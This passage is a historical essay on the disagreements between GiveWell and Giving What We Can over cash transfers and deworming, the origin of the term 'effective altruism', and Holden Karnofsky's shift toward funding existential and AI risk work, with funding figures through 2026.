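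This explained the ranking, but a commenter, Eric Friedman, asked why GiveWell should want to learn about a programme it expected to be less cost-effective. GiveWell answered that it could learn from cash transfers how well poor people invest for themselves, which matters for the design of all aid. Cash transfers could also absorb far more money than nets or deworming. These are good reasons to fund some transfers, but weaker ones for an ordinary donor to prefer GiveDirectly to SCI, since the benefit depends on GiveWell using what it learns.

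MacAskill had proposed replacing the ranking with conditional advice, such as recommending GiveDirectly to donors who did not want to make choices for the poor. GiveWell came close to this in 2013, when it stopped numbering its top charities and left donors to choose according to their own values.

His question about foundations had a partial answer. A GiveWell employee wrote in January 2013 that the world needed billions of dollars' worth of nets, and that large foundations preferred projects that would draw in other people's money. Good Ventures was already giving some money. Its *Year-End Grants to GiveWell’s Top Charities* records $250,000 for SCI in 2012, the same as the year before, and a larger grant to AMF. In 2013 Good Ventures promised 75% of the minimum that GiveWell wanted each top charity to raise, about $4.1 million in total. Shulman wrote that it was saving most of its money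 for better opportunities, as MacAskill had suspected.

### The trial in western Kenya

In November 2013, Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro released better evidence on cash transfers, from a randomised trial of GiveDirectly's own programme. Shapiro had co-founded the charity. Andreas Mogensen assessed the results for Giving What We Can in *Why we (still) don’t recommend GiveDirectly* (2014).

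The trial ran in the Rarieda district in 2011 and 2012. About a quarter of the recipient households got roughly $1,000, GiveDirectly's usual amount, and the rest got about $300. The researchers also randomised whether the money went to a man or a woman and, for the smaller transfers, whether it came all at once or monthly. They compared recipients with households that received nothing.

| Outcome | Effect of the transfers |
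|---|---|
| Value of assets | Up by 58%, or $279 adjusted for local prices |
| Ownership of an iron roof | 39%, against 16% without a transfer |
| Food consumption | Up by 19% |
| Days children went without food | Down by 42% |
| Spending on alcohol and tobacco | No increase |
| Farm and business income | Higher revenue, no significant rise in profit |
| Health and education | No significant improvement |
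| Reported well-being | Up by a fifth of a standard deviation |

The researchers also found that well-being rose among households that received nothing in villages where others received transfers, which counted against the worry that transfers cause resentment. They found weak evidence that these neighbours consumed less.

Almost all the data were self-reported, and recipients might have wanted to please the researchers. The only outcome that did not depend on self-reports was the level of the stress hormone cortisol, which did not fall significantly. Mogensen was not especially worried about this possible bias in the self-reports, because recipients had also reported no improvement in profits, health or education. He thought the larger limitation was that the trial could not measure long-term effects.

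Mogensen accepted that the trial partly answered MacAskill's complaint about thin evidence. But it also made cash look worse than GiveWell had assumed. GiveWell's model treated both programmes as investments, since deworming might raise a child's adult earnings and cash could buy things such as an iron roof, which saves the cost of repairing thatch. In 2012 the staff had assumed that recipients invested 75% of the money, but Mogensen estimated from the trial that they invested about 30%, perhaps less than half of that in roofs. The researchers put the return on a roof at 7% to 14% a year, whereas GiveWell's staff had used overall returns ranging from 5% to 54%.

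Other evidence from 2013 had made deworming look less effective too, so its estimated cost-effectiveness relative to cash stayed roughly the same. GiveWell's own best guess that year was that SCI's deworming was two to three times as cost-effective as cash. Mogensen also noted that the $1,000 given to one household could instead buy nets for more than 160 people or deworm more than 1,000 children.

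The groups therefore agreed on which programme had the higher estimate but disagreed about how much weight to give it. Hassenfeld had entered optimistic and pessimistic assumptions he considered reasonable into GiveWell's spreadsheet, and the results varied about 20-fold for SCI and 300-fold for Deworm the World. He ignored the comparison when deciding where to give. A two- or threefold advantage is small compared with these ranges, but a wide range alone does not make cash the better choice.

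### Whether to pay for more trials

In *Part III* of Giving What We Can's 2013 interview with Karnofsky, Wiblin and a colleague suggested that GiveWell, given how highly it valued learning, might have recommended two organisations that run randomised trials, the Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL) and Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA). GiveWell had given IPA a lesser, "standout" rating in 2011, but dropped that category in 2012 to concentrate its staff's time on the most promising charities.

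Karnofsky called the argument reasonable, but GiveWell had reviewed IPA and still could not tell what it would do with more money. Good trials take years, and only a minority had changed how GiveWell thought about aid. The most useful trials were in global health, where reviewers could combine many trials of the same treatment. He also distinguished funding more trials from "giving to learn", in which GiveWell predicts what a charity will do and then checks.

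Wiblin asked whether GiveWell needed to know in advance what the money would buy, since these organisations might choose well again if they had done so before. Karnofsky answered that donors should look at how often social science in general had influenced policy, and apply his usual discount to opportunities they knew little about. GiveWell's own record partly supports Wiblin's point, because its case for deworming depended heavily on a trial in Kenya and the later follow-up of the children in it.

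### Giving What We Can stops evaluating charities

The Oxford group stopped its own charity research around the end of 2016. A notice on Giving What We Can's *Schistosomiasis Control Initiative* dates the group's last assessments to late 2016 and refers readers to GiveWell, J-PAL and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. In *Giving What We Can review*, bmillwood reported that the researchers planned to try advising large donors instead, and wished the group had said more about what its research added to GiveWell's. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which then ran Giving What We Can, later explained that the research had not added enough. One of the researchers, James Snowden, left for GiveWell.

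Giving What We Can later adopted GiveWell's top charities as its own, including GiveDirectly, which it had twice declined to recommend. This lasted until August 2022, when GiveWell's *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option* (2022) removed GiveDirectly and all four deworming programmes from the list, including SCI (by then called the SCI Foundation) and Deworm the World.

GiveWell removed GiveDirectly from the list because it now required a top charity to have funding needs at least ten times as cost-effective as cash. Apart from some incentive grants, GiveWell had not directed additional money to GiveDirectly since 2015. Deworming could meet that requirement, but it failed a new one, a high likelihood of substantial impact, because GiveWell saw only a small chance that it led to large income gains later in life. MacAskill had expected the best health programmes to beat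 cash, and GiveWell now estimated that they were far more cost-effective. GiveWell's reason for removing deworming was closer to Karnofsky's old worry about high estimates that rest on little evidence.

GiveWell said its opinion of the five programmes had not changed, and it expected to keep supporting deworming through a new All Grants Fund for less certain opportunities. *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* (Green, 2022) reports that the economist Eva Vivalt nevertheless expected donations to move toward the remaining top charities. On 18 August, Giving What We Can announced in *Update to our recommended Global Health and Development charities* (2022) that it would follow GiveWell's change. Donors could still give to the five programmes through Giving What We Can's website.

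### Reviewing the reviewer

Giving What We Can then began to evaluate evaluators. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) judged GiveWell's process very strong and found mostly minor problems in the cost-effectiveness analyses its researchers checked. The researchers were struck by how much depended on subjective judgement, especially in comparing lives saved with lives improved and in some key figures for deworming. They thought reasonable people could reach different conclusions, but decided to keep relying on GiveWell.

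This was close to the outside review MacAskill had asked for in 2012, though limited. The researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, and their group already relied on GiveWell's recommendations.

For *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), Giving What We Can spent about twice as long on each organisation as before. Its researchers checked work on one of GiveWell's top charities and two other grants, and found that GiveWell's standards remained high. GiveWell had become more transparent and better at handling uncertainty, but still needed to justify its subjective inputs more clearly. The researchers also considered another evaluator, the Happier Lives Institute, which had found problems in GiveWell's deworming analysis. They called the decision whether to rely on it unusually difficult. They were not confident that the institute's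 process reliably found charities as cost-effective as GiveWell's, so GiveWell remained the only evaluator they relied on in global health.

### Recommendations and money in 2026

Giving What We Can still does not evaluate individual charities. Its *Donation platform* lists ten recommended charities and funds for 2026, all chosen by evaluators that the group's researchers have vetted. They cover animal welfare and global catastrophic risks as well as health. For donors who prefer not to choose, the group runs a fund for each area. The group says its health fund has sent $3.47 million to GiveWell's All Grants Fund since October 2024.

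GiveWell's top charities are the same four as in 2022. AMF provides mosquito nets, Malaria Consortium gives children preventive malaria drugs, Helen Keller International supplies vitamin A, and New Incentives pays families to vaccinate their children. In the year to January 2026, these four received only 29% of the money GiveWell directed, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). It was the first year that most of the money went elsewhere. GiveWell now recommends the All Grants Fund to its donors.

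GiveWell raised $616 million that year from more than 35,000 donors and directed $427 million to programmes. By the middle of 2026 it had committed over $400 million more and expected the year's total to approach or pass $1 billion, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The $1 billion commitment in the title came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

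Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that the organization has passed 10,000 lifetime pledges and $500 million in recorded donations. About 1,100 people took the 10% pledge in 2025, and the organization now has more than 11,000 members. Its community, which includes donors who have not pledged, records over $80 million in donations a year.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* estimates that a new member will give about $100,000 over a lifetime, less than a third of the roughly $330,000 per member that the group counted in its first year. The group credits its own work with about $15,000 of the $100,000, after subtracting what people would have given anyway, among other adjustments. Members stop giving sooner than the group had previously estimated, but those who continue give more over time.

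## The shared movement and its turn toward existential risk

While Karnofsky and the Oxford philosophers argued about deworming, they and their readers were becoming one movement. Some of its members thought donors could do the most good by reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Karnofsky doubted this in 2011, but by 2015 he had largely changed his mind.

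### A name for the Oxford charity

By August 2011 the directors of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to hire staff and planned to register the two groups as a single charity, which needed a name. They also wanted a word for someone who tries to do as much good as possible with their whole life. The usual term was a joke, "super-hardcore do-gooder", as MacAskill (2014) recalls in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*.

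The organisers drew up a shortlist of 15 names, among them Effective Utilitarian Community, Rational Altruist Network and Big Visions Network. Seventeen people voted, including MacAskill, Ord, Beckstead, Hutchinson and Mogensen, and Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. MacAskill had argued for "effective altruism", while Hutchinson preferred "rational altruism", a phrase GiveWell also used for a while. MacAskill's history dates the vote to 5 December 2011, but his later paper, *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, gives 3 December.

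The directors expected that the public would never see the name, and MacAskill thought the idea too abstract to catch on. Someone had already created a wiki page called EffectiveAltruism in 2003, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had written "effective altruist" in 2007. In March 2012 the blogger Jeff Kaufman still leaned toward "smart giving" or "effective giving" in *A Name for a Movement?*, but the following February he added a note that people had settled on "effective altruism". Singer then gave a talk on the subject, which went online in May 2013 and made the name much better known.

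That August, GiveWell's staff wrote in *Effective altruism* that they were "proud to be part of" the movement. They took it to mean doing as much good as possible with each dollar and hour, and being willing to work on any cause. This went against the advice GiveWell and Good Ventures had heard most often, to choose what they were passionate about. Karnofsky said in MIRI's interview *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses* that he had chosen to be an effective altruist more than he had concluded that effective altruism was correct.

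GiveWell also described a disagreement within the movement. Some groups wanted to work on basic philosophical questions, such as whether enabling a birth is as valuable as preventing a death. GiveWell accepted that such questions could be important, but thought further investigation often made little progress on them, so it preferred to study questions it had a better chance of answering.

GiveWell's example matters a great deal for existential risk. If creating a life is nearly as valuable as saving one, preventing extinction could be worth far more than any health programme, because many more people may live in the future than are alive now. A donor who is undecided about the value of creating lives has to justify work to prevent extinction mainly by the danger to people alive today.

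### Tiny chances of huge benefits

Karnofsky explained his objection to speculative causes in his 2011 post on expected value. He had met many people who thought that charities working to prevent sudden extinction must be the best, because the stakes were so high that any imaginable chance of success would justify supporting them. He compared this reasoning to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm a vast number of people by magic. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a number of victims large enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

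He answered on GiveWell's blog by applying the same Bayesian adjustment he used for health charities. He measured value in standard deviations of the donor's prior, which had a mean of zero. Suppose someone claims that an action is worth X, but the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of X, so the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.099 after the adjustment, while a claim of 100 is worth about 0.01, roughly a tenth as much.

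People who consider themselves cautious often adjust a claim by assuming a 99.99% chance that it is completely wrong and multiplying the claimed value by the remaining 0.01%. This would reduce a claim of a million to 100, whereas Karnofsky's formula reduces it to about 0.000001.

His result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stayed at 10 while the claim rose from 10 to 100, the adjusted value would rise from about 0.1 to about 1. So the formula gives no reason to dismiss a large claim backed by good evidence.

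Ord's first reply linked to "Probing the Improbable", a paper he had written with two colleagues about allowing for the chance that one's own argument is wrong. Karnofsky thought the paper made the mistake he had just described. It assumed a 90% chance that its argument was flawed and concluded that the argument would still make a large difference. Karnofsky said this could make an overaggressive claim look conservative.

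Ord answered that the paper was consistent with Bayesian probability but deliberately avoided normal and log-normal priors, which he thought were wrong for cases like these. He did not explain why, because he thought it would take the discussion too far off topic. Karnofsky replied that such priors were more reasonable than Ord believed, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them.

Amodei, who had worked out the formula, commented that he would probably never have to decide between an existential risk charity and a poverty charity. The existential risks he took seriously then were mainly asteroids and nuclear war, and he thought most other proposed threats were too distant and poorly understood. He later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

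A later reply on LessWrong, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, tried to work out how sceptical a donor would have to be. It assumed that a charity either achieves everything its estimate claims or achieves nothing. One speaker, Anna Salamon, had estimated that research on AI risk saved eight lives per dollar, or roughly one life for every ten cents. International aid that saves a life for $1,000 would then be the better choice only if her estimate had less than a one-in-10,000 chance of being right.

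That threshold depends on Salamon's figure, which was very speculative. If she was too optimistic by a factor of 1,000, the research would need a one-in-ten chance of working to match aid, not counting any benefit to future generations.

The reply's asteroid example has firmer numbers. An impact large enough to cause extinction has about a one in a million chance of happening per century, so preventing it would save about 10,000 living people on average. A search that ruled out an imminent impact cost roughly $100 million, or $10,000 per life, ten times the cost of saving a life through aid. For the search to match aid, a donor would have to value humanity's whole future at about ten times the lives of everyone now alive. The comparison therefore depended on the kind of philosophical question that GiveWell preferred not to spend time on.

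The author also argued that a prior strict enough to rule out such benefits had absurd consequences, and quoted a parody by Shulman which concluded that humanity must be doomed. The parody's reasoning was that if humanity survived to build a lasting civilisation, some charitable projects, such as asteroid tracking, must have been immensely valuable, but Karnofsky's prior made it almost impossible for any charity to be that valuable.

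The author tried a less extreme prior, under which one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Strong evidence can overcome odds like these. For example, someone who sees an acquaintance's face in a foreign country soon becomes sure who it is, though the odds against the meeting may have been billions to one. But nobody had evidence nearly that strong about what an AI risk charity would achieve.

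Karnofsky answered that he was objecting to charities whose only strong argument was the size of the stakes, and had never thought the adjustment defeated the case for existential risk charities in general. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled that of the supporters he had met of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's AI risk organisation, most had argued this way. MIRI itself opposed such arguments. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) maintained that the AI risk movement rarely used them and did not need them. This left open whether the chance of success was more than tiny.

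### GiveWell Labs and "blue sky" giving

GiveWell was already looking beyond global health. In September 2011, three weeks after Karnofsky's post, it announced GiveWell Labs, a programme open to any cause. The programme had $1 million to give, but soon gained a much richer partner, Good Ventures, which Cari Tuna had founded with Moskovitz. Tuna had joined GiveWell's board before the programme began. According to GiveWell, Good Ventures paid most of the programme's running costs and funded most of the grants it identified.

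Some supporters were uneasy about GiveWell's new direction. In *Objections and concerns about our new direction* (June 2012), GiveWell's staff acknowledged that they might favour projects they had helped design, and might become less systematic where results were hard to measure. But they doubted that their old method would find new top charities soon. Singer commented that GiveWell seemed to be turning away from the work that had made its reputation, and urged it to assess projects inside the major aid organisations. Karnofsky replied that this was part of the new direction, because supporting one project within a body like UNICEF meant restricting what the money could pay for.

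By 2013 GiveWell Labs was looking for "important, tractable, non-crowded causes" instead of proven charities. Its staff learned more from conversations than from studies. To find out about scientific research, Karnofsky read half a biology textbook and went to scientists' meetings.

Wiblin asked Karnofsky that year whether GiveWell would be too sceptical about areas such as catastrophic risk. In the second part of the interview, which Giving What We Can published in September, Karnofsky said he was more worried that it would not be sceptical enough. He said that people who tried to change the very far future by acting on very unlikely events had a "really bad track record". Yet he guessed that "blue sky" giving, to causes such as politics and existential risk, could be at least ten times as good as global health if donors did it well. He also feared that he was "just being crazy and overconfident".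 He didn't know whether Hassenfeld would agree, and Wiblin suspected he would not.

Wiblin shared the guess, so he was saving his money until someone found a better use for it. Karnofsky was still donating because he thought donors learned by giving. He argued that if every effective altruist waited, GiveWell would have no influence with charities and could not find anything better than AMF. Wiblin replied that GiveWell already moved about $10 million a year, so an extra $100,000 would give it little more access.

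A colleague of Wiblin's suggested a compromise. Donors could pay into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations until the donor chooses a charity, so that charities could see the money was there. Karnofsky thought this reasonable but hard to explain.

Wiblin's argument was stronger for a single small donor, and Karnofsky's for the movement as a whole. But Karnofsky admitted that the Labs' original $1 million had hardly mattered, because charities knew how much Good Ventures would eventually give. If that prospect already made charities willing to talk, small donors had less need to give early to help GiveWell explore speculative causes.

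### How Karnofsky changed his mind

GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. Open Philanthropy explained that this was partly because its work was becoming "extremely different from GiveWell's". Beckstead joined its staff from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Beckstead's doctoral thesis had argued that shaping the far future was overwhelmingly important. He and Karnofsky shared a house.

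In January 2014 Karnofsky talked about existential risk with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky*, he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a broader group that includes disasters humanity would survive. He doubted there was a sharp line between the two.

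Karnofsky (2016) explained his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and in the longer document that accompanied it. He had first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007, and accepted that a very powerful AI might not share human values. But few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, and he assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to make. His best guess at such a counterargument was that developers could build AI as a tool with no goals of its own.

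Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues had no particular reason to dismiss the risks of AI, but were mostly uninterested or afraid of seeming unserious. The following year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it attracted a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that the problem of giving AI the right values was real. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. After a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he concluded that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

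This was a good reason to stop deferring to experts who had not studied the question, but it did not show how large the risk was or whether donors could reduce it. Karnofsky wrote that the case was far from settled.

He had also misjudged how the leading advocates reasoned. Key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute generally thought they could argue that their main scenarios had at least a 1% or 10% probability. These probabilities are far larger than those in Pascal's Mugging, though the chance that any one grant prevents a catastrophe could still be very small.

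Karnofsky had become less strict about evidence in general. In 2007 he thought people rarely achieved much unless they could try something, see the result and adjust. He then studied the history of philanthropy and found more successes than he expected among foundations that had little such feedback. He still thought giving to GiveWell's top charities was reasonable for people with little time, and he rejected the claim that it was irrational for anyone who cared about future generations.

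### Where the turn came from

Little of this began with Giving What We Can. In 2007, two years before it launched, Karnofsky met Shulman and other people who worried about AI, and he associated them with the blogs that led to LessWrong. The book that influenced him most came from the Future of Humanity Institute. In his account for Open Philanthropy, he mentions Giving What We Can mainly as a sign that this community was becoming more interested in altruism.

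But the Oxford groups had members in common. Ord led Giving What We Can and worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Beckstead had been a trustee of Giving What We Can and a researcher at the institute. Karnofsky credited Beckstead with some of his exposure to other people's views, but called his changing social circle a relatively minor influence. He may have underestimated it, since people are poor judges of how much their friends affect them. He gave more weight to the public reaction to Bostrom's book, which is easier to check.

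The surveys in EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* also suggest that the movement began turning toward existential risk before Open Philanthropy did. In 2014, before Karnofsky had made AI a priority, 54% of the effective altruists surveyed supported at least one cause concerned with existential risk or the far future, and 71% supported work on global poverty. People could choose more than one cause. By 2019, 22% of respondents said they had switched to long-term causes since joining the movement. These causes received about a third of the movement's funding in 2022.

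Good Ventures' money had more effect on the scale of the work. In 2016 Good Ventures and other donors gave over $100 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, not counting grants to GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy was advising a few very rich donors who accepted debatable judgements, so it did not have to persuade the thousands of people who had come to GiveWell for strong evidence. The money alone does not explain the choice of AI, since Open Philanthropy was also working on farm animal welfare, immigration and land use.

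### After the separation

Open Philanthropy left GiveWell on 1 June 2017. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) wrote that if the two groups had first met that year, they would not have merged. Some people had misunderstood what Open Philanthropy was looking for because they associated it with GiveWell's standards of evidence. He also did not want Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants to damage GiveWell's reputation. He stepped down as GiveWell's co-executive director but stayed on its board.

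By then Open Philanthropy was making grants to help the effective altruism community grow, with Beckstead in charge. It had previously avoided this work, partly because of the staff time it would take. Open Philanthropy funded both the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute.

The founders of Giving What We Can were also turning toward existential risk. In 2020 Ord published *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argued for prioritizing the long-term future.

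Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run the Future Fund, a grant programme funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill advised it. Both resigned in November 2022, when Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Giving What We Can announced in December 2023 that it would leave the umbrella charity, which had renamed itself Effective Ventures. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, the month the Future of Humanity Institute closed.

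Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has separate staff and finances from GiveWell. But Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's. GiveWell (2017) wrote that the two organisations still shared many core values, in a page about their relationship last updated in December 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures may pay no more than 20% of GiveWell's operating expenses.

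GiveWell has not withdrawn its 2013 statement about effective altruism, and its blog still puts two posts from that year first under that topic. Its own work remains in global health and poverty. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the programmes it funded in its 2025 reporting year will save 86,000 lives.

Coefficient Giving has increased its funding for GiveWell's recommendations, though it also funds work on AI risk. On 30 November, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would provide $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over two years. With the money already promised for 2026, the total is $4.5 billion.
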